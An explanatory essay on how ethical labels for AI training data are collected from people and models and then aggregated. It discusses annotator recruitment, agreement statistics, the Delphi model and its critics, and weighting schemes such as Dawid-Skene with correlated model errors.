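# Combining human and automated labelling of ethical judgements in AI training data

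## Ethical labels and how they enter training data

AI systems learn ethical distinctions partly from labelled examples. A label is a recorded judgement attached to an example, such as the word "wrong" beside a described act or a note that one answer to a question is better than another. Developers collect labels and train models to reproduce them, so the labellers' judgements help to shape what a chatbot later recommends, excuses or refuses. The labellers were once people, often crowdworkers paid by the task on online platforms. Language models, which are AI systems trained to produce text, can now label examples too, usually by following written instructions, and many projects use both. An annotator is any person or model that assigns a label.

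### One case, several labels

Suppose a woman has promised to help a friend move house. On the way, she stops to help a stranger whose car has broken down, and she never reaches her friend. An annotator might give a verdict of "wrong" or "not wrong" on what she did. If asked instead for a rating from 1 (fine) to 5 (very wrong), the same annotator might choose 2 to register the broken promise without condemning her. A rationale gives the reason for the label, such as that she could at least have phoned.

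An annotator can also label the case without giving a verdict on the act. If the woman asks a chatbot whether she did wrong, it might draft two answers, one assuring her that a real friend won't mind and the other telling her that stopping was reasonable but that she owes her friend an apology. The annotator picks the second. The prompt, the two answers and the annotator's choice together form a preference pair.

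Some datasets attach several labels to each case. Kumar and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, gave people moral dilemmas in six languages and asked them to choose between two actions and explain the choice. The participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how far the choice reflected following rules, doing good for the majority, respecting rights and acting with good character. The data used in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025) pair each situation with a moral category such as fairness, a rule of thumb, and a judgement such as "you should". These extra labels help show the reasons behind a verdict. Two annotators may both write "wrong" about the Saturday case, one because they think promises should almost never be broken and the other only because the woman forgot to phone. If the story were changed so that she phoned, only the first annotator would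 still write "wrong".

### Detecting, predicting and judging

People use "ethical label" for answers to quite different questions. Detection labels record whether a text expresses a moral value. For *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026), 23 trained annotators marked tweets for moral foundations (broad categories of moral concern that psychologists use, such as fairness) and recorded whether each tweet invoked the foundation as a virtue or a vice. *MoVa* (2025) brings together 13 public datasets for classifying morals and values, and one of its frameworks is the philosopher Bernard Gert's list of ten common moral rules, including "do not break promises". An annotator who applied Gert's list to the Saturday case would mark the promise rule as relevant without judging whether the woman did wrong.

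Predicting what people would say about a case is different from judging whether the act was actually wrong, but the two are easy to confuse because the output can be the same single word. Xie, Hirst and Xu (2020), in *Contextualized moral inference*, built a system that predicts people's intuitive judgements of short moral stories, and tested it on three datasets from moral psychology.

Of the three, prediction is the easiest to check against a fact. A researcher can put the Saturday case to a thousand adults in a named country and count the answers, though the result holds only for that population at that time. Detection allows a partial check, since the text is fixed and the instructions define the categories, but trained readers still differ over what a tweet conveys. Judging has no comparable test, because nobody has a way to measure whether the broken promise was wrong. *A Word on Machine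 Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a contest that Francis Galton described in 1907, in which people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess came very close, and weighing the ox could confirm it.

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that survey answers describe what people say they would do, and that to conclude from them what a machine ought to do is to derive an "ought" from an "is". Scoring a model's ethics, they add, also assumes that moral facts exist and that researchers can discover them. Philosophers dispute these assumptions. Emotivists hold that "murder is wrong" expresses an attitude and is neither true nor false, while error theorists hold that all such claims are false. LaCroix and Luccioni argue that engineers cannot take the existence of moral facts for granted, though they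 do not endorse either position.

Some labels can still be criticised. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, treats moral ground truth as generally unattainable but makes an exception for extreme cases. That seems right, since an annotator who marks torture for fun as acceptable has made a mistake on any moral view worth building into a product. Cases like the promise are harder because reasonable people disagree about them. Even so, of the 69 papers surveyed in *Beyond Verdicts*, 52 scored language models' moral judgements against some reference standard, such as the answers of crowdworkers or experts.

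A system built to predict moral judgements can also end up making them. In 2021 Liwei Jiang and colleagues released Delphi, a model trained on people's responses to everyday situations, and called it a model of descriptive ethics. Talat and colleagues object that a system that answers "it's wrong" is being prescriptive, whatever its builders intended, and that it treats the average view as the correct one. They give the example of prejudice against Roma people, which majorities hold in parts of Europe. A model could predict those majorities' views perfectly and still give terrible advice about how to treat Roma people.

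### From a described case to a trained model

The first step is to choose the cases. Kumar and Jurgens began with 16 dilemmas from psychological tests and prompted a language model to write variants that stressed nine factors, such as emotions or legality, which gave 144 new scenarios. They added 200 dilemmas from Reddit, which a model had rephrased and supplied with two possible actions. People then labelled the dilemmas, but a model had already determined each one's wording and the two actions on offer. The choice of cases also limits what can be learned from the labels. Snoswell and colleagues found that almost all the studies in their survey used cases whose morally relevant features someone had already picked out. This is also true of the Saturday story, which states that there was a promise, while in a real conversation that fact might be hard to notice among a page of small talk.

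The next step is to write instructions that define the label. Talat and colleagues note that Delphi's answer to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "it's bad", which is sound medical advice but hardly a moral judgement. "Should" is similarly ambiguous, since it can refer to a person's wishes, goals or duties. The chapter *Inter-annotator Agreement* describes the usual remedy, which is to write guidelines, have several annotators apply them to a sample, and repeat until they agree well enough to begin full-scale labelling. A single annotator may then label the rest, which is efficient for grammar but in ethics can mean that one person's view determines most of the labels.

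Annotators label fewer scenarios when they answer more questions about each one. Kumar and Jurgens's participants each labelled seven scenarios when they answered the full set of questions, and thirty when they only chose an action. Three people labelled each scenario, and combining their answers is called aggregation. If two of the three call the woman's act wrong, the majority label is "wrong". A soft label would instead record that two-thirds chose "wrong".

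A classifier, which is a model that assigns labels to new cases, then learns from pairs of situations and their recorded judgements. Given the Saturday case, it assigns a probability to each possible label. If it gives "wrong" 0.4 and the recorded label is "wrong", training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise that probability. Over the whole dataset, training aims to maximise the sum of log p(label | situation), the log-probability that the model gives to the recorded labels. Talat and colleagues point out that even complete success yields only a good imitation of the population that supplied the judgements.

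Preference pairs need a different kind of model. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, a score. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard method, which rests on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. If the two answers to the woman's question have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that an annotator prefers the first is

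P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 points gives about 0.88. Training raises the scores of the answers people chose relative to the ones they rejected. Developers then generate many answers with a language model, score each with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing, and no point on the scale marks where an answer becomes ethically acceptable. Lambert similarly notes that the chosen answer in the data is only better than the alternative shown, and that both may be wrong. Training data can also lose the strength of an annotator's preference. Some early projects let annotators express a preference on an eight-point scale, then reduced each rating to a simple choice between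 the two answers before training.

The last stage is evaluation, in which developers compare the model's output with labels they held back from training. If the same annotators supplied both the training and test labels under the same instructions, the evaluation will not reveal any bias they share.

### Who assigns the labels

In human labelling, people assign the labels without seeing a model's answer. In machine labelling, a model assigns them, and preference labels made this way are called AI feedback. In a hybrid pipeline, people and models both contribute to the final labels, usually to save money while keeping people on the hard cases. Artemova, Tsvigun and colleagues (2024), in *Hands-On Tutorial*, use "hybrid labeling" more narrowly, to mean that the model labels simple items and people label complex ones. The same tutorial lists subjective evaluation among the tasks that are hard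 to hand to a language model, and ethical judgement surely belongs there. The leading AI companies' reliance on each source is not public, and Lambert describes the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models as unknown.

### Measuring agreement

Whoever does the labelling, researchers usually judge the result by inter-annotator agreement, the extent to which annotators give the same labels. The raw percentage misleads, because two people who both say "wrong" most of the time will often match by luck. Cohen's kappa, the most common correction for two annotators, removes the matches that luck would produce:

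kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two annotators label 200 cases of broken promises.

| | Second says "wrong" | Second says "not wrong" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First says "wrong" | 145 | 15 | 160 |
| First says "not wrong" | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The two annotators agree on 170 of 200 cases (85%), and each labels 80% of cases "wrong". If they had labelled at random at those rates, both would have said "wrong" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of cases and "not wrong" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.53, which is roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If each had said "wrong" only half the time, the same 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70.

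The correction for chance can produce odd results when nearly every item gets the same label. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two raters checked whether edits to 100 texts had changed the intended feature. One said yes every time and the other said yes 98 times. They agreed on 98% of the items, but the agreement expected by chance was also 98%, so kappa was zero. Kappa is hard to interpret without the underlying percentages.

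Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators. Krippendorff's alpha compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, and it works even when some labels are missing. The tweet project needed this because each of its 23 annotators labelled only about a seventh of the collection. On both measures, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

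Annotators tend to agree less when a question calls for more ethical judgement. For *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people labelled the same 100 everyday dilemmas. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.92 on whether an action would benefit the person described, but only about 0.32 to 0.36 on which action was preferable. Careless annotators would have had low agreement on both questions, so the gap probably reflects real moral disagreement. *That is Unacceptable* (2025), which concerns the public "cancelling" of people accused of moral wrongs, reports a similar drop, from an alpha of 0.501 for the stance annotators saw in a text to 0.222 for how acceptable they found it.

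### Agreement and correctness

Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, a standard survey of these measures, states their underlying assumption that data are reliable if the annotators can be shown to agree. Reliability here means consistency. Artstein (2012) illustrates its limits with two thermometers, a mercury one that varies by 0.1 °C and an infrared one that varies by 0.4 °C. The mercury thermometer is more reliable, but if it was badly calibrated, it will consistently give the wrong temperature.

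Two groups of human annotators can each be consistent and still disagree with each other. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) examined 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated for qualities such as coherence and relevance. The task did not involve ethical judgement. Each panel was internally consistent, and a single crowdworker's ratings correlated at above 0.6 with the average of the other four. Yet the correlation between the two panels' averages was at most 0.07. Either set of ratings would have passed a reliability check, but a model trained on one would have learned almost nothing about the other. The paper does not establish which panel was right or why they diverged.

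The same data show why annotators must work independently for their agreement to count as evidence. The experts rated the summaries twice, and the second time they could see one another's earlier scores. Their alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71, but the increase alone doesn't show whether they corrected real mistakes or gave way to each other.

One can check a thermometer in melting ice, but ethical labels have no such reference point outside the extreme cases. High agreement does not show that the labels are correct, because annotators who share a background may share its blind spots. Talat and colleagues cite the justification of slavery in the nineteenth-century United States, which was once widely accepted. A panel of slaveholders could have labelled slavery as acceptable with a high kappa. Low agreement does not show that the labels are mistaken either. If annotators split evenly over the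 woman who stopped for the stranger, each may have read the case carefully and weighed the promise differently.

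## How people label ethical judgements

Before labelling begins, a project's organisers decide whom to recruit, what to ask, how much of each story to show and which answers to discard. Even when people supply every label, any of these decisions can change the ethical view that ends up in the data.

Delphi, a system that gives verdicts such as "it's wrong" on everyday situations, learned from human labels on a large scale. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, about 1.7 million judgements that they assembled from existing crowd-labelled datasets. They published a revised account, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. Each of Delphi's answers is a prediction of what the people who labelled the data would say about a new case, although some critics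 class Delphi as machine annotation.

### Recruiting annotators

The Norm Bank draws on far fewer people than its size suggests. About 87% of its examples derive from a single dataset, *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020), for which crowdworkers wrote and labelled rules of thumb such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". After a qualification process, 137 workers took part and wrote 292,000 rules, an average of about 2,100 each. Of these workers, 89% identified as white and 7% as Black, and 94% had spent at least ten years in the United States. A view that few of them held could hardly appear in the data, however many rules they wrote.

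A different pool of raters might have given different answers. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) measured how much ratings vary with the rater's background. They recruited 100 people through Prolific, an online research platform, and asked each to rate the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). These ratings are safety labels rather than moral judgements of acts. More educated, male and liberal raters tended to give lower scores, while people who used social media often or had more experience of online abuse tended to give higher ones. Ten of the 13 traits tested were statistically significant predictors, but together the traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis allowed for combinations of traits. Features of the requests explained 27%.

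A rater's education, gender and politics would therefore be weak predictors of any single rating. They could affect a majority label more, because a small shift in the average rating can change the majority when raters are almost evenly split.

Other recent work also counts against simple demographic explanations. *Who and What?* (2026) analysed ratings of offensive language from annotators in several countries, fitting a separate statistical model to each half of the annotators. The only trait that had an effect by itself in both halves was a moral attitude, concern for care, meaning the avoidance of harm to others. In many of the remaining effects, a trait mattered only for texts with certain wording. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose the preferable action in everyday scenarios, with ten raters per scenario. Demographic groups were consistent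 in how often they favoured actions that displayed a given trait. But these rates are averages over many scenarios, so two groups can have the same average while disagreeing about particular cases.

Researchers can look for such differences only if someone recorded who the annotators were. The public release of Social Chemistry omits these details, so for *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025), the researchers had to ask the dataset's creators for the gender, age and income of the people who had labelled 400 of its rules.

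### Writing the instructions

Forbes and colleagues told their workers to explain the basics of social norms as they would to a five-year-old. Each rule had to make sense by itself and include both an action and a judgement of it. It also had to be general enough to cover several situations, so a rule about sharing macaroni cheese with a younger brother was too specific. Given the case of the woman who broke her promise in order to help a stranded driver, a worker might write "it's bad to break a promise" and "it's good to help people in trouble". Both rules are sound, but they don't settle what she should have done when they conflicted.

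The workers also estimated how many people would agree with each rule. The dataset contains both this prediction and the worker's own judgement of the act.

Li and colleagues wanted personal views, so they gave raters only an example for each end of the scale, a question about the weather in Seattle and one about trafficking children, and told them to place everything else according to their own values. Annotators for *MFTCXplain* (2025), a multilingual dataset about moral language in hate speech, instead attended lectures, discussed readings and practised with a coding guide until they knew moral foundations theory at close to expert level. Such training suits a detection task, where the aim is to apply a theory consistently. It would be a mistake in a survey of people's values, because it would replace some of the differences between annotators with the guide's definitions. *MFTCXplain*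 also had only one annotator each for Persian, Italian and English, so every label in those languages reflects one person's reading.

### Showing the cases

Most of the Norm Bank's judgements began with a single sentence. Forbes and colleagues collected 104,000 such prompts, including the titles of posts on two Reddit forums where people confess or ask whether they have behaved badly, and titles from the advice column Dear Abby. A title omits most of the story, and the person who wrote it was often involved in the dispute. One example is about wanting to call the police on the neighbours. Forbes and colleagues note that this might be worse if the neighbours are African American, because of racial profiling, but a worker who saw only the title could not take that into account.

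The form of a case can matter as much as its content. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022), a later version of the critique described above, cites an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in writing and in virtual reality. *MM-SCALE* (2026) restores some context by showing annotators an image of the setting. The annotators rate how acceptable several actions would be there, such as letting in someone who has stolen from them before, and then select what helped them decide. The image gives some details that a title leaves out, but whoever picked it also decided what the annotator would notice.

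### Checking and discarding labels

Organisers check labels to catch careless work, but checking for agreement also removes cases on which careful people differ. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) describes ETHICS, a dataset that supplied about 21,000 of the Norm Bank's examples. For its short everyday moral scenarios, five workers relabelled each case, and the project kept it only if at least four of them agreed. For longer stories from Reddit, which Delphi's training did not use, the project required 95% of the votes to agree. It saved some evenly divided stories separately to test whether models could detect disagreement.

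A four-out-of-five rule also lets some contested cases through. Suppose the public is evenly divided over the woman and her promise. Five random people could answer in 32 equally likely ways, and in 12 of these at least four people agree. The case would therefore pass 37.5% of the time and enter the dataset as though it were settled, with a label decided by chance. If 70% of the public thought she did wrong, it would pass about 56% of the time. Other ways of combining conflicting labels keep the minority's answers.

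### From human labels to the Norm Bank

Delphi's 1.7 million training examples come from a smaller number of human judgements, because Jiang and colleagues used templates to turn each existing judgement into several examples. One Social Chemistry rule is that it's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend. The Norm Bank pairs this statement with the answer "yes, it's ok". A program also reversed the rule to make "It's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend", which it paired with "no, it's ok". Other templates turned the action into a question or added the situation that had prompted the rule. These variations help a model handle different phrasings, but they add no new moral opinions.

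The conversion also changed what some labels meant. Social Bias Frames, another of the sources, contains social media posts that workers marked as offensive or inoffensive. In the Norm Bank, an "offensive" label became a verdict that posting the text is bad. For these posts and for ETHICS, the wording of the verdict came from a list the researchers wrote, so no annotator chose between, say, "it's bad" and "it's wrong".

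### What Delphi learned

Delphi often adjusts its answers sensibly to context. It labels killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. To measure its accuracy, Jiang and colleagues took 1,000 random examples held back from training and asked three crowdworkers whether each of Delphi's answers was plausible. By majority vote, 92.8% of the answers were plausible, compared with 60.2% for OpenAI's GPT-3, 82.8% for GPT-3 when its prompt included worked examples, and 79.5% for GPT-4 without examples.

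The comparison favours Delphi because, unlike GPT-4, it had trained on judgements from the same datasets that supplied the test questions, and so had learned how these workers tend to grade and phrase things. Much stronger models have also since replaced GPT-4. The score measures only how often crowdworkers accept Delphi's answers.

Delphi's ability came from its earlier training as well as the Norm Bank. Jiang and colleagues built it from a version of Google's T5 language model that had already been trained on a large body of text and then given extra training in common sense. The system reached 86.9% accuracy with only 0.1% of the Norm Bank's training examples, or roughly 1,400, and 93.2% with all of them.

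Some of Delphi's mistakes look like failures to generalise. It classed "performing genocide" as acceptable if it creates jobs, and torturing a cat as acceptable if others don't see it. It also classed practising the drums as okay at 12:15pm but rude at 12:30pm. Hardly any annotators can have held these views, so the mistakes probably didn't come from the labels.

Other mistakes probably do reflect the annotators. Delphi classed eating with the left hand in India or Sri Lanka as normal, although many people there consider it unclean. Jiang and colleagues also combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups, and counted each Delphi answer that denied a group a right as an error. The error rate was 1.3% overall but 6.1% for groups defined by social and economic status, such as poor and homeless people. When the researchers changed "have the right"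 to "should have the right", the overall rate fell to 0.2%. This suggests that some of the errors were descriptions of an unjust world, because a statement such as "Poor people have the right to own property" can be a claim about what happens as well as what ought to happen.

To reduce these errors, the team collected about 200,000 more question-and-answer pairs based on queries that the public had typed into Delphi's online demonstration, many of them about race or gender. Annotators saw Delphi's answer to each query and corrected it if they thought it was wrong. This stage therefore combined human and automated labelling, unlike the original Norm Bank, which people had labelled. A retrained version, Delphi+, cut the overall error rate to 0.7%.

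Outside researchers have asked whose morality Delphi's answers resemble. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022) adapted standard psychological questionnaires for Delphi. Its answers put personal autonomy ahead of community and religion, and care and fairness ahead of loyalty, authority and purity. Younger Americans also tend to rely on autonomy, and American liberals tend to stress care and fairness. *Apolitical Intelligence?* (Rystrøm, 2023) compared Delphi's answers on social issues with those of users of ISideWith, a website that matches American voters to parties. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Delphi's match with Democrats was 0.11 higher than its match with users overall, and its match with Republicans was 0.14 lower.

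Both results fit what is known about the annotators, but they don't prove that the annotators caused them, since T5 could have picked up similar leanings from its earlier training. ISideWith's users are also not a representative sample of Americans. Rystrøm's other finding was that Delphi's confidence was unrelated to how divided people were on a question, so users could not rely on it to tell a disputed verdict from a widely shared one.

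### The dispute over Delphi

Talat and colleagues object first that the Norm Bank mixes moral judgements with other kinds. Besides the soy-milk example, they point out that Delphi answers "you shouldn't" to drinking coffee both if you are Mormon, which reflects a religious rule, and if you are pregnant, which reflects medical advice. Jiang and colleagues say in the 2025 paper that they were deliberately inclusive, and cite psychologists who find no coherent line between morality and social convention. This is a fair defence of including etiquette, but not of including medical advice. The Norm Bank's builders could have separated these kinds of judgement, because Social Chemistry's workers had marked whether each rule concerned morality, social norms or some other kind of advice.

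Talat and colleagues object to treating common opinion as an ethical verdict. They argue that societies revise their ethics through debate and dissent, as they did over slavery. A model that derives norms from existing judgements relies on majority opinion and gives nobody a chance to argue back, which they call "populism without democracy".

In their 2025 reply, Jiang and colleagues accept part of this. They acknowledge that a model trained on crowdworkers' judgements is liable to absorb their shared prejudices, and they present the Norm Bank as a record of particular people's views, not necessarily ones they endorse themselves. They appeal to the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that collecting people's moral judgements across many cases could reveal patterns in them. Rawls later added that general principles of justice should correct those patterns, and that the patterns should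 in turn inform the principles. On this account, Delphi supplies only the patterns, without the principles needed to correct them.

As a step towards the second half, the team built a version that combines Delphi's predictions with rules based on Bernard Gert's list and searches for the most consistent overall verdict. They call it a hybrid, though it is not a hybrid pipeline. Its accuracy was 3.7% higher on difficult questions from the public demonstration and 2.0% lower on the Norm Bank. Jiang and colleagues answer critics who think moral disagreement makes the project unworkable by pointing to evidence from law, anthropology and psychology that there is widespread moral agreement as well as disagreement. This evidence is reassuring about murder but helps less with prejudice against Roma people, which a local majority may share.

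The main question is whether Delphi only describes moral opinion, and the critics seem to be right that it does more. In the preprint, Jiang and colleagues compare it to the World Values Survey, which reports people's moral views without endorsing them. But a survey gives percentages for a named population, whereas Delphi outputs "it's wrong". If it instead output "most of a group of mainly white American crowdworkers would disapprove", few people would mistake that for advice. In the 2025 paper, the researchers also went beyond description when they used Delphi to select the most morally positive continuations for a story-writing model, which made its predictions of opinion a standard for another system's output.

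Talat and colleagues' last major objection is about accountability. A crowdworker can explain, defend or retract a judgement. Delphi combines thousands of these judgements into a verdict on a new case, which the workers have not considered and cannot control. Jiang and colleagues state that Delphi is not ready to guide people's decisions, and have released the system and its data for others to examine. The version with Gert's rules also lets a reader trace a verdict to the considerations behind it. These measures make errors easier to find but do not establish who is accountable for them.

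### Standing, pay and working conditions

The accountability objection gives a reason to use human annotators even if a model could guess their answers: people affected by a system have a claim to help decide how it should treat them. They may also notice things that others miss. In Li and colleagues' study, people who had experienced online abuse gave higher harm ratings. Their experience could have helped them recognise harm, but it could also have made everything look more threatening.

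People can also object to the question. *Just a strange pic* (2025) had annotators rate the harmfulness of AI-generated images and let them comment in their own words. Some used the comments to raise moral and safety considerations that the instructions had left out. Social Chemistry's workers could mark a rule as confusing, vague or low quality, and did so for 2% of rules. An objection helps only if someone reads it and can change the task. *MFTCXplain* made this possible by having researchers discuss ambiguities with annotators throughout the work. Workers who are given only a fixed set of ratings have to choose one or leave the task.

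Pay and the choice of platform affect who does the work. Fraser and colleagues cite research showing that American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the platform used to collect Delphi's data, tend to be younger, poorer and better educated than the US population, and are more likely to be white. Payment by the task also gives workers a reason to answer quickly, or to let an AI system answer for them without saying so. The 2025 Delphi paper gives the average pay rate for annotators as US$15, without a unit of time.

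The material can be tiring and unpleasant. In Li and colleagues' study, each participant rated 150 requests, some of them about self-harm or harm to children, and answered 58 questionnaire items on values, empathy and related traits. Tired people may fall back on habitual answers, which would look like stable moral views in the data. *MM-SCALE* warns annotators about sensitive content at the start and lets them leave at any time. This protection is clearly right, but it may affect the labels if the people most distressed by a subject are the most likely to leave, because the remaining ratings will then come from those who mind it less.

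Cost limits how many people can judge each case. Li and colleagues needed 15,000 ratings to get 100 opinions on each of 150 requests. The same coverage for Social Chemistry's 292,000 rules would take about 29 million ratings. Fifty people labelled each of the 400 rules mentioned earlier, but most of the others have detailed labels from only one person.

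## Turning conflicting labels into a training signal

When people label the same case differently, the developers have to decide what the model will learn from it. Suppose three people judge the woman who stopped for a stranded driver and never reached her friend. Two label the act "wrong" and the third labels it "not wrong". The developers can train on the majority's answer, give more weight to annotators who seem reliable, record the two-to-one split, or have the model predict each person's answer separately. The first two options sensibly limit the effect of the mistake if the third annotator misread the story, but they can remove a moral opinion from the data if that annotator read it carefully and decided that the stranger's need came first.

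### Majority labels

The usual argument for majority voting comes from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies when a question has a right answer and each voter independently has more than a 50% chance of finding it. A majority is then more likely to be right than a single voter, and larger groups do better still. Three annotators who are each right 70% of the time will reach the right answer by majority vote about 78% of the time.

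The theorem doesn't cover questions on which people hold different values. Suppose 60% of annotators think an emergency excuses a broken promise, 40% think it doesn't, and both groups answer consistently. With a large panel, the 60% would determine the label in every such case, and the data would look as though everyone had agreed. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) point out in *What Majority Labels Hide* that majority labels also affect testing, because a model that gives the minority answer in a two-to-one split counts as wrong.

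*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats combining labels as a problem for social choice theory, the study of voting rules. This approach suits moral disagreement better than Condorcet's argument does, because choosing a rule then means deciding whose views should count.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

Majority voting gives careful and careless annotators the same weight. Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed the best-known alternative in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They wanted to combine patient histories taken by several doctors without knowing the true answers.

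Their model gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often that annotator chooses each label for each true category. A strict annotator might have this one:

| | Labels it "wrong" | Labels it "not wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Act is wrong | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Act is not wrong | 0.60 | 0.40 |

This annotator's "wrong" is weak evidence, because they are only about 1.6 times as likely to use that label for a wrong act as for one that isn't wrong. Their "not wrong" is much stronger evidence, because they are eight times as likely to use it for an act that isn't wrong as for one that is. A single reliability score wouldn't show this difference.

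To find the probability that the true label is k, the model multiplies a prior by one likelihood for each annotator:

P(k | all answers) ∝ π(k) × θ₁(k, y₁) × θ₂(k, y₂) × …

The prior, π(k), is the share of all cases whose true label is k. The term θ₁(k, y₁), from the first annotator's matrix, is the probability that this annotator would give their answer, y₁, if the true label were k. Dividing each label's product by the sum of the products for all labels turns the products into probabilities.

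This formula can favour a label that only a minority of annotators chose. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example from labelling word meanings. Two of three annotators choose the first of two meanings, but the formula gives it a probability of only 0.11. This is partly because the first meaning is rare, with a prior of 0.2. Even with equal priors, its probability would be only 0.34, because the annotator who chose the other meaning is more accurate.

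In practice nobody knows the matrices in advance, so Dawid and Skene estimate them with the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm. It can start from the majority labels and count how often each annotator matches them, which gives a first estimate of the matrices. It then uses the matrices to recalculate the probability of each label, re-estimates the matrices from those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilise.

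This can work well when a right answer exists. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested the method on simulated annotators. With five annotators per item, the method recovered 94.4% of the true labels, compared with 87.3% for majority voting. Two of the 12 annotators were adversarial, meaning they were usually wrong. Replacing them with mediocre ones shrank the advantage over majority voting to 3 to 3.5 percentage points.

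### Adding models to the panel

The same formula can combine people's labels with a model's. In this example, each of the three people who judged the Saturday case has an assumed accuracy of 0.7 for both labels, and the two labels are assumed to be equally likely beforehand. A language model with an assumed accuracy of 0.9 then labels the act "not wrong", and after that a second model does the same. The table omits the equal priors because they cancel out.

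| Labels so far | Product for "wrong" | Product for "not wrong" | P(wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: wrong, wrong, not wrong | 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147 | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063 | 0.70 |
| Add one model: not wrong | 0.147 × 0.1 = 0.0147 | 0.063 × 0.9 = 0.0567 | 0.21 |
| Add a second model: not wrong | 0.0147 × 0.1 = 0.00147 | 0.0567 × 0.9 = 0.05103 | 0.03 |

One model is enough to overturn the human majority. A person's label changes the odds by a factor of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, while a model's label changes them by a factor of 9, so one model counts for about 2.6 people. If all three people had labelled the act "wrong", the two models would still have brought the probability of "wrong" down to 0.14. A unanimous group would need six people to outweigh both models.

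If the 0.9 figure came from a test of how well the model predicts most adults' answers, it is evidence about public opinion and does not settle whether she did wrong.

The last row of the table also assumes that the two models make mistakes independently. If the second model were an exact copy of the first, its label would add no information, and the probability should stay at 0.21.

### Models that make the same mistakes

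Models often learn from similar data, and their mistakes overlap. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) represents this overlap as a common factor that affects all the models' answers to a question. Most measurements of the overlap so far come from tasks outside ethics.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

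Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted the overlap into a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven developers answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The number of effective votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, no number of extra models could bring the total above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. On a separate test of preference pairs, they were worth about two votes.

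Applying Kohli's correlation to the Saturday case gives a probability of about 0.11 after the second model's label, instead of 0.03. This is only an illustration, since the correlation on moral questions could be higher or lower.

More sophisticated weighting did little to solve the problem. The Dawid–Skene method was right 70.7% of the time on Kohli's main dataset, compared with 72.0% for majority voting, though it did slightly better than majority voting on another dataset. The method can go wrong here because models that share a mistake make one another look more accurate. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated. The most correlated pair came from different companies, Anthropic and Google. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth four to six votes, but this figure is rough because it comes from random draws on the pooled human answers,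 not from real panels.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result on a legal test. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

### When dissent looks like error

Correlated errors are a problem even for factual questions. Moral questions add a deeper problem, because the Dawid–Skene method estimates each annotator's accuracy from the consensus. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) already applies a variant of the method to moral-foundation labels.

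Suppose ten people label a large set of cases. Eight of them share one view of promises and two hold a stricter one. The consensus mostly follows the eight, so the algorithm might estimate that each of them is 90% accurate and each of the other two is 60% accurate. A label from one of the eight would then change the odds by a factor of 9, and a label from one of the two by a factor of only 1.5. The two stricter labellers would go from a fifth of the votes to less than a twentieth of the total weight, even though neither was careless.

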